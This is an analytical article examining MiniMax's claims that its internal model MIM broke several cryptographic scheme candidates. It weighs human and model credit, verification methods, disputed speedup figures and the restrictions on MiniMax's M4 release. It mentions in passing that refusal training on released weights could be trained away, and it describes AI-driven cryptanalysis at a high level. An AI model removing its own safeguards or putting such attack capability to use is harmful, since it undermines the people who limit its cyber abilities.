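Among the targets, Waterfall, Blender, LOCKER, ROLLO and DRS were competition entries that never became standards. The ARADI attacks do not break the full cipher, and the McEliece and HAWK results apply to challenge sizes. COLM made its competition's final selection but never became a NIST standard.

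The statement concerns only the attacks MiniMax published. MiniMax does not describe a determined attempt by MIM to break AES, RSA or SHA-256, so the statement is not evidence that they withstood one. None of MiniMax's examples from CryptanalysisBench involves AES or the other six ciphers in the benchmark's challenge set.

Someone may still use one of the less common designs, or may have copied a faulty reference implementation into a product. According to Faisal, MiniMax notified the affected schemes' authors before it published, which would have given them a chance to correct their code or warn users.

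## What the model did and what the researchers did

In TechNode's paraphrase of MiniMax's statement, the findings "primarily originated from its internal model", and the research team organized and verified them. "Primarily" leaves open that people made some of the findings. "Organized" could mean that the team sorted finished results into reports, or that it decided during the research which of the model's ideas deserved more time.

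MiniMax's own post is less consistent about who did what. The company first writes that the research team "used" MIM to conduct automated cryptanalysis, then credits the model with identifying the flaws. In its summary of the results, it says MIM broke the NIST candidates and solved the public challenges. But for the peer-reviewed designs, it writes that "we extended our scope" and credits the same "we" with the forgeries and key recoveries. In the first sentence of the Chinese announcement, as Yicai and NetEase relay it, the research team both uses the model and uncovers the flaws.

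The pronouns were probably not chosen to divide credit carefully. Faisal attributes the attacks on COLM and SBC-VOLE, two of the peer-reviewed designs, to the model itself, as does the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (2026) in *又一国产模型官宣，AI开始走进科学发现的核心地带*. But all these outlets rely on MiniMax's public statements, so their agreement doesn't strengthen the claim.

### From choosing a target to writing it up

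For the old NIST candidates, MiniMax writes that it used "the same setup as the original paper", meaning the CryptanalysisBench paper. That setup forbids anyone from helping the model during a run, so if MiniMax followed it closely, the model had no human help during those runs. No published rules governed the work on peer-reviewed designs and public challenges, so researchers had more room to direct the model there.

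People made the main choices about which targets to attack, for both the benchmark and the peer-reviewed designs. Fluri and colleagues assembled the benchmark, and Gao notes that MiniMax decided to go straight to its harder tier. In the standard setup, the model chooses only which security goal to attack. For the peer-reviewed designs, MiniMax acknowledges a human decision most clearly when it writes, "we extended our scope."

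Choosing a target is part of the skill in cryptanalysis. A specialist who picks a new design because one component looks fragile has already done some of the searching, and has contributed much more than someone who gives the model every scheme from a conference and keeps the ones it breaks. MiniMax's summary doesn't explain how COLM, SBC-VOLE and the block cipher ARADI were chosen. HAWK and the McEliece puzzles were more obvious choices, since other people had already solved some instances.

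**Supplying papers and code.** Gao reports that in the Tier 2 tests MIM received only public papers and reference code, with no hints at any point. This roughly matches the benchmark's rules. However, "public papers" could mean only the designers' own documents or also other people's attacks. The distinction matters a lot for the hash function Waterfall, because a model that had read the earlier theoretical attack would have started much closer to a practical one.

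The "no hints" claim also needs qualification. The benchmark's standard instructions include an assurance that the scheme can be broken. If MiniMax kept them, MIM had a good deal of encouragement, though no technical hints. Encouragement made a difference in Anthropic's AES project.

Public accounts contain much less detail about what MIM received for the other targets. Phoenix Tech reports that MIM's attack on HAWK built on Anthropic's earlier research. MIM must therefore have had that research in some form, but it is unclear whether a researcher supplied it, the model looked it up, or it was in the training data.

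MiniMax gives the model more credit for finding the weakness than for any other stage of the work. It writes that MIM identified "several previously unknown structural flaws". Phoenix Tech claims more broadly that both Claude and MIM did more than follow explicit steps from researchers, and that they looked for mathematical relationships nobody had noticed and proposed new solutions. It cites an unnamed insider as saying that MIM is a new model for internal use only, but it cites nobody who watched the model work.

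Dividing the credit between the model and the staff also leaves out earlier cryptographers, who had already found attacks of some kind on Waterfall, HAWK and the McEliece puzzles. Gao quotes Matthew Green as saying that AI's greatest strength is trying combinations of existing mathematical tools more thoroughly than people do. A model that works this way can produce a new attack from mostly old ideas. The claim that a finding originated with MIM therefore means most where MiniMax reports a flaw that nobody had recognized, as in SBC-VOLE, and least for HAWK, where MIM's contribution was speed.

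**Writing the attack program.** MiniMax says MIM wrote the attack program, and the benchmark's rules support this because they require the model to write it. The case is slightly less clear for the post-quantum schemes LOCKER and ROLLO-I, because MIM repaired their reference code first. The benchmark normally tests a model against the code as the designers submitted it, so the repairs may have gone beyond a standard run. MiniMax doesn't say whether the model decided to make them or a researcher asked for them.

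Work on the NIST candidates seems to have continued after the first successful runs. Gao's account includes two versions of the Waterfall attack and tests of the LOCKER and ROLLO approach on 27 configurations, far more than a single benchmark task requires. The LOCKER attack used 12 processor threads, but the benchmark provides eight cores, so the published time may come from different hardware.

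The peer-reviewed designs show the same pattern. According to Phoenix Tech, the SBC-VOLE attack recovered keys for six parameter sets and two versions of the code. Repeating an attack across settings is easy to automate, but either a researcher or the model had to decide that one success wasn't enough. MiniMax credits MIM with the engineering that made the attacks on the public challenges fast, though the company must have provided the machines, including a 64-core server.

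According to TechNode's paraphrase, the research team handled both the checking and the writing up. On the benchmark, a scoring program makes the first check, and the team's verification would be additional. The accounts don't specify whether MIM drafted any of the eight technical reports.

Straznickas and Weis also listed "directing" the AI among their tasks on HAWK. MiniMax's statement, as reported by TechNode, doesn't mention directing, but the company's own post says the team chose new groups of targets, so its staff did at least some directing.

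### "Automated", "blind" and "independent"

In its post, MiniMax uses three expressions that seem to describe how much the model did alone, but it doesn't define any of them where they appear.

"Automated cryptanalysis" has a strong sense and a weak one. In the strong sense, a program gives the model a scheme, the model attacks it, and another program scores the result, all without human intervention. CryptanalysisBench works this way, so MiniMax's benchmark runs were automated in the strong sense if the company followed the setup. In the weak sense, software does the analysis while people choose the problems, read the output and decide what to try next. Anthropic's AES project was automated in this weaker sense, and MiniMax's work on peer-reviewed designs may have been too. Yicai's version of the announcement also describes the work as "systematic", which suggests many targets but leaves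 unclear how much people did between targets.

MiniMax uses "blind run" for the Waterfall attack. The term could mean any of the following:

- The researchers withheld the earlier theoretical attack from the model.
- The model had no way to search for information about Waterfall.
- The researchers removed the scheme's name.
- Nobody sent the model any messages during the run.

The context suggests that "blind" means the model was not given the earlier attack. MiniMax introduces the benchmark by writing that a good test must separate "reasoning from memorized papers", and it mentions the theoretical work on Waterfall immediately before the blind run. But the benchmark already forbids models from looking up attacks, so every run in the standard setup would be blind in this sense. Either the Waterfall run had some further restriction, or MiniMax applied the term to one result when it fit all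 of them.

Under any of these readings, a blind run limits only what the model receives during the test, so the model can still draw on what it learned in training. The earlier attack on Waterfall had been public for years, so MIM may have seen it, or a summary of it, before the run. But nobody had published an actual collision, so MIM can't have copied one from memory. The run is good evidence that MIM could produce a working attack, but weaker evidence that it thought of the underlying approach unaided.

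MiniMax also writes that MIM's "independent reasoning traces" show that the model can analyze the mathematics directly. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes as it works through a problem. "Independent" might mean that the model reasoned without human help, that it didn't rely on earlier papers, or that the traces came from separate runs. A reader with the raw traces could probably tell which meaning is correct.

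According to NetEase, MiniMax stated that it had made the traces public "in the form of technical reports and code". Unlike a trace, a report usually puts the argument in order and leaves out dead ends, and it rarely records who suggested each step. It can show that an attack makes sense without showing how the model arrived at it. MiniMax may have included raw traces in its reports, but its statement doesn't establish that.

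### What is missing from the record

Anthropic's headline claims in July were at least as bold as MiniMax's. Anthropic wrote that Claude, which had earlier found programmers' errors in cryptographic software, could now find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. According to The Hacker News's summary of the company's account, the model largely conducted the research itself, while people provided direction, computing resources and extensive verification.

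The companies differ more in what they published to support such claims. The table compares Anthropic's two projects with what is known about MiniMax's benchmark runs. Entries marked "if standard" hold only if MiniMax followed the benchmark's setup exactly.

| Detail | Anthropic on AES | Anthropic on HAWK | MiniMax on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Researcher's five messages, all public | Described but not public | The benchmark's own, if standard |
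| Human input during the work | Visible in the messages | Mostly project management, according to Anthropic | None, if standard |
| Working time | About a week | About 60 hours | Two hours per attempt, if standard |
| Cost of model use | About $100,000 | About $100,000 | Not given |
| Number of failed targets | Not given | Not given | Not given |

TechNode, Faisal, NetEase and Phoenix Tech give no prompts, development times or costs for the peer-reviewed designs and public challenges. They also don't report how many attempts the model made or when people intervened, and there is no standard setup from which to infer these details. Any fuller record MiniMax has released would be in the technical reports and code.

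The prompts would be the best evidence of who had the central idea. Anthropic's published messages on AES contain no hint of the mathematical idea, but there is no similar evidence for COLM or SBC-VOLE. A researcher might have asked MIM to look for any weakness in a scheme, or told it to examine one suspicious component. Either request could lead to the same attack, but in the second case the researcher would deserve much of the credit.

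A person can make a decisive contribution without giving technical help, as the AES researcher did by refusing to let Mythos Preview quit. MIM may also have needed pushing. If it kept working on a hard problem for days without being pushed, it would differ from Mythos Preview in a way that is arguably more interesting than the speed of its attacks. Readers would need a log of the messages to know.

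A count of failed attempts would show how much selection people did. This matters less for practical attacks, because a program can discard the ones that don't work. Selection takes much more expertise for theoretical attacks, such as those MiniMax reports on 9 to 12 rounds of ARADI. If MIM produced many plausible arguments and the researchers identified the few sound ones, the researchers did an important part of the work. The count would also help readers judge the successes, since breaking one scheme in five is more impressive than breaking one in a hundred. Anthropic's July disclosures are no better than MiniMax's at reporting failures.

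The model's working time and cost reveal more about how it succeeded than about how much people helped. One copy of a model that finds a flaw in two hours has done something quite different from a thousand copies that try variations for a month, even if nobody intervenes in either case. Extra time also raised Claude Mythos 5's benchmark scores considerably. The running times that MiniMax publishes can't be used instead of working time, because they cover only the finished programs.

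Credit for the attacks also depends on the tools the model had. Gao writes that Anthropic equipped Mythos Preview with software for writing code, manipulating mathematical expressions and checking results automatically. If MIM had similar tools, a whole system produced the attacks, and people designed part of that system for the purpose. An outsider who gave the same model a plain prompt might get much worse results.

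Gao describes Claude in July as a "semi-autonomous" research assistant because people still had to decide the direction of the research. By that standard, MIM was also semi-autonomous, at least on the peer-reviewed designs, because MiniMax's researchers decided to extend the work to those designs. The public evidence doesn't show that MIM needed less direction than Claude did. That evidence is strongest for the benchmark runs, but even there it depends on MiniMax's brief statement about the setup.

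Anthropic's record was useful partly because outsiders could consult it almost at once. Three days after the announcement, a member of a cryptography mailing list asked whether anyone had found a more detailed description than the newspapers had given. In *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2026) replied with a link to Anthropic's post, which he said linked to a draft paper and a document on Claude's train of "thought".

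Outside researchers could settle some of these questions by testing MIM themselves, even without the original logs. MiniMax has not released the model's weights or an API (a way for other people's software to use it), but qualified researchers can request access by email, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). With enough access, they could test MIM on cryptographic schemes that nobody has attacked before, record every message they send and count the failures.

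## How the findings were checked

MiniMax argues that cryptanalysis is self-verifying because an attack program either recovers the secret or fails. The company writes that this leaves "zero room for hallucination", meaning plausible but false output from a language model. It says a single flaw in the mathematics or the code makes the entire attack fail.

This argument is a good one for attacks that run to completion, because a wrong key won't decrypt a message, however persuasive the model's explanation is. But MiniMax also makes claims about novelty, speed and theoretical complexity, which a successful run doesn't settle.

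| Claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Waterfall-256 | Hash both messages with an independent program |
| Forgery | COLM | Run the official verification on a message the key's owner never encrypted |
| Key recovery | ROLLO-I-128 | Attack many fresh keys and test each result |
| First practical attack | Blender-256 | Search earlier publications and ask specialists |
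| Speedup | 43,400-fold on McEliece puzzles | Time the best earlier program on the same puzzles and a comparable machine |
| Theoretical attack | ARADI, 9 to 12 rounds | Have specialists check the derivation and test its parts |

### Attacks that run

A successful test is close to conclusive for collisions, forgeries and recovered keys if the test is sound. Fluri and colleagues supply a testing program for the old NIST candidates, but their benchmark does not include COLM, SBC-VOLE or ARADI, so MiniMax needed its own tests for those. If MIM wrote both an attack and its test, both could contain the same misreading of the specification, and the test would still pass.

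A forgery test can easily make the mistake of accepting a copy of an old message, which takes no skill to produce. To prevent this, the program has to confirm that the forged message differs from everything the key's owner encrypted.

The attacks also have to target the schemes as their designers specified them. MIM patched errors in the LOCKER and ROLLO-I code, and the patches could have accidentally changed the schemes, in which case the attacks would break slightly different designs. Someone could rule this out by writing new implementations from the specifications and running the attacks against those. A break of the 2019 version of ROLLO also doesn't automatically apply to later versions.

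Discussing recent work on McEliece, Saarinen (2026) points out in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that some attacks work only for certain parameters, or even certain keys. This doesn't matter for a challenge puzzle, where the only task is to recover one particular key. For a scheme such as ROLLO-I-128, though, readers need to know how often the attack succeeds against fresh keys, which a running time of six seconds doesn't show.

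A program can also work for a different reason from the one its author gives, so finding one collision doesn't confirm the theory behind the attack. To test the theory, researchers would have to run the attack repeatedly and compare the work it took with the work the theory predicted. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, published on 20 November, the same date as MiniMax's own post, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe using AI agents to attack weakened versions of SHA-3 and of hash functions built from AES. The team, led from Tsinghua University, writes that a successful run certifies the model's mathematics as well as the break, which seems too strong.

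### The theoretical attacks on ARADI

Nobody can run the attacks that Gao reports on 9 to 12 rounds of the block cipher ARADI, so the self-verification argument doesn't apply to them. By MiniMax's own standard, "on-paper derivations and complexity estimates aren't enough." The company estimates how much computation, data and memory each attack would need, and a specialist has to check that the estimate includes every step.

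Liu and colleagues found that models routinely make mistakes when they analyze, on paper, attacks that need very large amounts of computation. The models miscount how many values the attacker is free to choose and leave out some of the resources the attack needs. Finding such errors can require reading dozens of pages of algebra.

MIM's practical attack on eight rounds gives some support to the attacks on more rounds. If those attacks use the same mechanism, the eight-round runs have tested much of it. Liu and colleagues recommend working up one level at a time in this way, and argue that a working attack at one level makes the theory for the next trustworthy. It does make the theory more believable, but the extra rounds need extra steps, and the eight-round attack would still work if those steps contained an error.

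Human experts make similar mistakes. On 25 June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues described an attack on the signature scheme HAWK that would require only moderately more computation as the key size increased. If correct, it would have been far more damaging than the one Anthropic published a month later. Their attack depended on four unproven assumptions, and they explicitly did not claim that HAWK was broken.

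Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, then tried to build the attack with help from two language models. It took about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts to model much of the algorithm and begin testing the assumptions. At the smallest size, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded, compared with none of 51 at twice that size.

The fifty-one trials prove little, because the earlier success rate would probably have produced no successes in so few trials either. Saarinen found stronger evidence by tracking a quantity related to the number of attempts the attack needs. The original estimate was that the number of attempts would grow about eightfold when the size doubled, but this quantity grew about 360-fold. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions and published the analysis on 5 July, ten days after the original paper. Cong Ling, who co-wrote that paper,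 later acknowledged on NIST's public forum that colleagues using AI had found that an assumption was invalid.

MiniMax is right that running code exposes errors that careful readers miss. Outside researchers could check the ARADI estimates the same way, by implementing the parts small enough to run and comparing the resources they use with the predictions.

### The team's verification and a stricter procedure

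The research team also did its own verification, but TechNode gives no details. The team might have rerun MIM's programs, which would catch a false report of success, or it might have written new tests and rederived the mathematics, which would catch many more errors.

Liu and colleagues describe a stricter procedure, in which they fix the exact target and the available computing power before the agents start. Some agents, the explorers, then look for attacks, while others act as referees. A referee receives only the specification, the claim and the supporting files, not the discussion behind the claim. The software also prevents it from importing the explorers' code, so it has to rebuild the scheme and the tests from scratch. Different referees examine the mathematics, the code and the scope of each claim. If one raises a blocking objection, the claim can't advance until the agents resolve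 it.

The scope referees check whether an attack stays within a scheme's official parameters. Two of the team's 13 practical results use settings outside the official range. Both attacks run and pass their tests, but Liu and colleagues label them separately so that readers don't mistake them for solutions to the official problems. They also limit the paper's main claims to attacks they have run, and keep their theoretical estimates in a separate archive.

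For each result, the researchers published a worked example and a short standalone program that checks it in less than a tenth of a second. Their best-known result, a collision for a six-round version of the SHA-3 design, solves a public challenge that had been open since 2011. The challenge's official leaderboard lists the collision, so people outside the team have accepted it.

The referees in this procedure are also language models and may share the explorers' blind spots. The evidence that the procedure works comes from the team that invented it. Still, a reader can see which errors each step should catch. MiniMax's staff may have been equally careful, but a reader can't tell that from the word "verified".

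### Papers and code

The reports and attack programs that MiniMax posted on GitHub are the best evidence it has offered. Anyone can read, run and time the programs and show whether they work, so MiniMax would be taking a large risk by publishing a false result.

But the code only helps if someone examines it. A cryptographer who had worked on network security for the Beijing Olympics told Gao that, for a result to be sound, researchers must state what the attacker is allowed to see and how many queries the attacker may make. They must turn the idea into a working algorithm, produce a key, forgery or collision that others can check, and report the time, memory, data and computing power it took. The attack must also work reliably under ordinary conditions and withstand review by a third party, which is the only one of these requirements MiniMax can't meet on its own.

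Outsiders also can't use the code to repeat the discovery. They can rerun the Waterfall program to confirm that the attack works, but only someone with access to MIM could test whether the model would find the attack again.

### Were the McEliece solutions new?

Outside records of the McEliece puzzles complicate MiniMax's claim to have solved 55 of them for the first time. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) ran its challenge in 2023 and 2024 and offered $10,000 for each of the harder puzzles. By the May 2024 deadline, the highest-numbered puzzle anyone had solved was TII-83. MiniMax's solutions came too late for the contest, but TII's official scripts can still check a key.

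Several researchers solved more puzzles earlier in 2026. Bardet, Lemoine and Tillich (2026) published one attack in *An attack on the CFS scheme and on TII McEliece challenges*. Hemmert (2026), of the German federal cybersecurity agency, used another to break a number of previously unbroken puzzles in *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing*. In August, Saarinen (2026) extended Hemmert's approach in *HOVER*, recovered five more keys and posted them online. Saarinen credits a language model with discovering the main shortcut, so AI-assisted attacks were already solving these puzzles three months before MiniMax's announcement.

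| Puzzle | Saarinen's time | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII-252 | 6 minutes 15 seconds | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 3 minutes 11 seconds | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-240 | 3 minutes 6 seconds | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-213 | 6 hours 45 minutes | 144 GiB | 28-processor server |
| TII-129 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 80 GiB | 28-processor server |

The number in each name is a poor guide to difficulty. TII-252 took minutes on a laptop, while TII-129 took hours on a server. According to Saarinen, the number measures how long it would take to try every possible private key, and nobody would attack the scheme that way. For TII-252, that would take 2^252 steps. High numbers alone therefore don't show that the puzzles MiniMax describes as "previously unsolved high-order instances" were hard.

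MiniMax's count of 55 new keys may still be right. The company recovered 94 keys, and the other 39 could include all those that Bardet, Hemmert, Saarinen and others had already published. Anyone can check this by comparing the lists. Even if all 55 are new, the result is less surprising than it would have been in 2024, because these researchers had already shown that many of the puzzles were vulnerable.

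### The 43,400-fold speedup

Gao reports that the best earlier result took 9.2 hours for one puzzle and that MiniMax's program took as little as 1.8 seconds, which Gao gives as a 43,400-fold improvement. But 9.2 hours is 33,120 seconds, so the improvement is 18,400-fold. Faisal gives the same 9.2 hours and a range of 1.8 to 5.36 seconds for MiniMax's program. At the slower time, the improvement is about 6,200-fold.

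If MiniMax's program took 1.8 seconds, a 43,400-fold speedup would mean the earlier program took 21.7 hours. If the earlier program took 9.2 hours, MiniMax's would have to have taken about three-quarters of a second. Most likely, the largest speedup comes from a different puzzle from the one behind these times. MiniMax may also have adjusted for differences in hardware. Neither press account explains the figure.

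The accounts also disagree about what MiniMax's program was faster than:

- TechNode refers to "existing implementations".
- Gao refers to the best result published at a leading cryptography conference.
- Faisal refers to Anthropic's multi-GPU cluster.

Faisal may have confused this comparison with the one for HAWK, where the earlier computation was Anthropic's. The opening summary of MiniMax's post doesn't resolve the disagreement because it gives only a range, "hundreds to tens of thousands of times" over "prior state-of-the-art solvers".

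Cryptographers have argued before about the difference between existing implementations and the state of the art. In *New decoding record*, an online discussion of another McEliece challenge, a critic objected to a 2022 paper that claimed faster algorithms. The defense was that the paper claimed an improvement only over "available" implementations. The critic replied that anyone who claims a better algorithm has to compare it directly with the best previous one. The best method may exist only on paper or in untuned code, so a program that beats the available code may still use a worse method.

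Saarinen's results show that a program's measured speedup also depends heavily on the choice of puzzle. If a new program solved each of the five puzzles in the table in 1.8 seconds, it would be about 100 times as fast as Saarinen's on TII-240 and 13,500 times as fast on TII-213. Both figures would be accurate, but a company would naturally prefer to publicize the second.

Hardware can distort a comparison of running times in either direction. On HAWK, elapsed time alone understates the advantage of MIM's program, because it used one core and Anthropic's used 96. If the earlier McEliece program ran on graphics processors, as Faisal's account implies, counting processors won't give a fair comparison, and the cost of renting each machine would be a better measure.

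A fair test would run MiniMax's program and the best earlier one on the same puzzles, on comparable hardware, with equal effort spent tuning each. It would count all preparation time and report typical results as well as the largest. Gao credits MIM's speed partly to mathematics and partly to code written for modern processors. Researchers could separate the two effects by rewriting the older method's code to the same standard. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to believe that MIM's program is much faster than at least one earlier program, but there is little reason to rely on the figure of 43,400.

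### Replication and replies

Faisal wrote on 23 November that nobody had yet confirmed an independent reproduction of MiniMax's results. The German web magazine Dr. Web ran an article that day headlined *MiniMax-KI soll Verschlüsselungen aus der Forschung geknackt haben* (Seyfferth, 2026), in which "soll" marks the statement as a claim the magazine does not vouch for.

Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic publicly noted the results, and Gao reports that Henry Yuen, a quantum cryptography expert at Columbia University, used them as an example in a lecture. Neither Faisal nor Gao says that Alpöge or Yuen ran the code or checked the mathematics, so these mentions don't count as review.

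Faisal doesn't report any replies from the designers MiniMax had notified. Such replies can be valuable because designers know their own specifications and have a strong incentive to find mistakes in an attack. The team behind Classic McEliece (2026) published a reply in June to a paper that announced a full key-recovery attack. The paper's phrase "efficiently derived" had given readers the impression that the attack was fast, but the team pointed out that, by the paper's own estimates, it was much slower than one already described in the scheme's documentation. That earlier attack itself required far too much computation to be practical.

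HAWK's designers, by contrast, withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic's attack on it was announced, which is very strong confirmation of the attack.

Outside experts respond fastest when an attack might affect systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, one of which described new quantum methods for attacking two current standards. Cryptographers had publicly assessed the threat by the next day (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Few people have a similar reason to spend a week on Waterfall or LOCKER, so a lack of replies about those schemes would not suggest that experts doubt the attacks.

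COLM won a competition and SBC-VOLE is a recent design, so their designers could quickly tell whether MIM attacked the scheme they specified and whether the flaw is new to them.

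## MiniMax's models from M2.7 to M4, and where the internal model fits

When MiniMax announced MIM's attacks, its newest public language model was M3.1 Flash, released in October. It launched M4 on 3 December, 13 days after the date on the cryptanalysis post. In that post, MiniMax describes MIM as an "internal-only research model" and does not give its size, architecture or version number.

Knowing which model MIM is would help readers judge its role. If it is a general-purpose model, it learned cryptanalysis through broad training. If MiniMax trained it specifically for this work, the company's staff contributed more to the attacks than accounts of individual runs suggest, because they would have chosen the practice problems and built the programs that scored the answers. The answer also affects whether outsiders can ever test the model, since MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights but is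 keeping MIM internal.

### M2.7, M3 and M3.1 Flash

MiniMax's models reportedly played a part in research eight months before the MIM announcement. M2.7, released on 18 March 2026, autonomously improved its own training process over more than 100 iterations, according to ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026). In each iteration of this kind of work, the model usually makes one change, a program scores the result, and the change stays if the score goes up. Cryptanalysis can work in much the same way.

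The number of iterations is weak evidence of how independently M2.7 worked, because it doesn't show who decided what to measure, who designed the process, or how much the model improved.

ciw.news also reports that M2.7 matched leading US models at software engineering for about a fiftieth of the price. MiniMax kept the weights closed at launch, as another Chinese AI company, Z.ai, had done with a model of its own. This was a notable change for a company that had gone public two months earlier on a reputation for open models.

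M3 followed in June and M3.1 Flash in October. They were the two language models on MiniMax's website menu when it published the post about MIM. AI companies generally use "Flash" for a smaller, faster model, so M3.1 Flash was probably not MiniMax's strongest system that autumn. Both the English post and the Chinese announcement, as IT Home relays it, call MIM the company's "latest" internal model, so it was presumably newer than M3 and M3.1 Flash.

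### A second test of an internal model

In late November, MiniMax published another evaluation of an internal model, on reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates without its source code). Three Chinese outlets, Jiemian (2026), TMTPost (2026) and the technology site DoNews (Yang, 2026), covered it under the headline *MiniMax披露内部模型逆向评估结果*. Jiemian dates the post to 28 November, and Yang's report is the most detailed.

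MiniMax had the model reproduce a well-known and very complex commercial program. Yang reports that it ran about 2,000 subagent sessions, which produced about two million lines of code and 10,000 automated tests. The new program had most of the original's functions. In a separate test, the model had to recover the logic of 100 heavily protected code samples. It succeeded on 70% of them in a single attempt, and on 94% with eight attempts and feedback from a checking program.

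The account of this experiment includes a failure rate, the number of attempts and a description of the tools, details that are missing for most of the cryptanalysis. MiniMax's staff gave the model analysis software, compilers, a testing framework and a program for coordinating agents. The company acknowledges that the work still depended on this custom engineering, and that the model succeeded on the first attempt much less often against the most heavily protected software. It also cautions that the experiment covered only certain core modules and did not amount to building a mature commercial product independently.

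If the same model attacked the cryptographic schemes, it may have had similar support. Outsiders can't check the reverse-engineering results, though, because MiniMax destroyed the code, the compiled programs and the logs after recording its measurements.

According to Yicai, MiniMax ran the test to find the limits of the model's abilities before releasing it publicly, so that it could design suitable safeguards. The company was therefore planning to release this model in some form. Yang reports that MiniMax was considering limiting or removing public versions' ability to clone whole programs. M4 came out five days after the date Jiemian gives for the post.

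### M4

On its launch page, *MiniMax M4*, MiniMax calls M4 "the most intelligent model we have ever trained". CoinLab dates the launch to 4 December rather than the 3rd, probably because of time zones. The file names of the page's benchmark charts include a timestamp equivalent to 23:42 on 3 December in Beijing, so the page may have gone up around midnight there.

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them, about 2.4%, for each token. Running it therefore takes much less computation than its total size suggests, but a computer still needs access to all the parameters, which would take up about 2.7 terabytes at one byte each. Few individuals will be able to run M4 on their own hardware even after MiniMax publishes the weights, though companies and governments could.

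Much of M4's design responds to a shortage of computing power and fast memory. While a language model writes, it keeps data about every earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole text. M4 can handle a million tokens at once, and at that length the stored data can fill a chip's fast memory. MiniMax reports cutting the data stored per token to a quarter of the amount in its previous design. It also moves most of the stored data to solid-state drives. The system predicts which pieces M4 will need next and loads them while the chip is busy with an earlier step.

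These changes help M4 run on Chinese chips. MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. Both the model and the hardware differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of M4's design. A lower cost per token would be valuable for long research projects such as Anthropic's work on AES.

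After the initial training, MiniMax used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. This stage used 20% as much computing power as the initial training. During this stage, MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them.

MiniMax says that M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks the company observed. Its examples include coding, chip design, finance, computer use and "RSI", which usually stands for recursive self-improvement, or using AI to improve AI. The RSI work continues the kind of work that ciw.news described for M2.7. Cryptanalysis is not among the examples, although MiniMax had announced MIM's results less than two weeks earlier.

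### Who can use M4 and MIM

MiniMax limited what the public can do with M4 from the start. *MiniMax M4* (Dobler, 2026) reported on 4 December that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and would deliver the weights later. According to CoinLab, MiniMax reserves a full "cyber edition" for vetted research institutions.

| Model | Who can use it | Cyber abilities | Weights |
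|---|---|---|---|
| Public M4 | General users | Reduced | Held back pending a safety evaluation |
| M4 Cyber edition | Vetted research institutions | Full | Not given |
| MIM | Qualified researchers, on request by email | Not given | Not published |

Reducing M4's abilities and delaying the release of its weights address different risks. While M4 runs only on servers that MiniMax controls, the company can monitor requests, block a customer or tighten the safeguards. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. If MiniMax reduced M4's cyber abilities by training it to refuse certain requests, others could then train the refusals away. Removing the underlying knowledge would be harder to reverse, but neither Dobler nor CoinLab says which method MiniMax used.

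The delay also benefits MiniMax commercially, because customers who want M4 have to use the company's own service in the meantime. MiniMax gained the same advantage when it kept M2.7's weights closed in March. The safety concern may still be sincere, but the delay alone is weak evidence of how dangerous MiniMax thinks M4 is. The Cyber edition is somewhat better evidence, since offering a separate version to a small group of institutions takes extra work.

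Access to MIM is even more limited. CoinLab gives no criteria for approving researchers' requests and doesn't name anyone who has received access. MIM has no API, so it is also unclear whether approved researchers could run the model themselves or would have to send schemes to MiniMax's staff. Outsiders would need direct access to measure how much guidance MIM needs.

### The interview with MiniMax's safety head

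Li Guancheng, MiniMax's head of AI safety, discussed the restrictions in an interview that the South China Morning Post published on 7 December. The newspaper presented the interview as a warning that concerns about encryption may make restricted, closed-source AI necessary, although MiniMax built its reputation on open models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the article, *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), Li said that an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST.

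None of the candidates that MiniMax lists as broken became a NIST standard, so some reports are wrong to say that MiniMax broke NIST standards. NIST rejects many designs, but most people know it for the standards it publishes, so the error is easy to make.

The timing probably added to the confusion. Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November, did concern current standards. CoinLab reports that the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in the same week as M4's restrictions, and that the price of bitcoin fell on fears about AI and encryption. It adds that bitcoin does not use the schemes MIM broke for signatures or hashing. AIAIAI.FYI correctly describes the algorithms as submissions, but it says the story matters because encryption protects bank data and messages, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that MiniMax could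 break the encryption on both.

Li also reportedly said that MiniMax had shared its findings with the schemes' designers, which agrees with Faisal's account.

Li also reportedly said that MiniMax trails OpenAI in cryptanalysis. Public benchmark results can't confirm this, because Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 and MiniMax gives no total score for MIM. The remark is fairly credible because companies rarely volunteer that a competitor is ahead. It may also have been convenient for a safety head, since it makes MiniMax's own model sound less alarming.

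### Is MIM an early version of M4?

MIM could be an early version of M4, one of the specialists that MiniMax merged into M4, or a model that the company developed separately. Any choice among these is an inference from dates and wording. The name doesn't help, because MiniMax writes that it "will call" the model MIM, which suggests that it made up the label for the post. MiniMax would also have had good reason not to use the name M4 two weeks before launching it.

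The dates fit well with the internal model being an early version of M4. A model with 2.74 trillion parameters usually takes weeks or months to train, and MiniMax also had to train and merge the specialists before the launch on 3 December. So some version of M4 almost certainly existed by 20 November, and probably while the team was still working on the attacks. The description "latest internal model" would naturally fit it.

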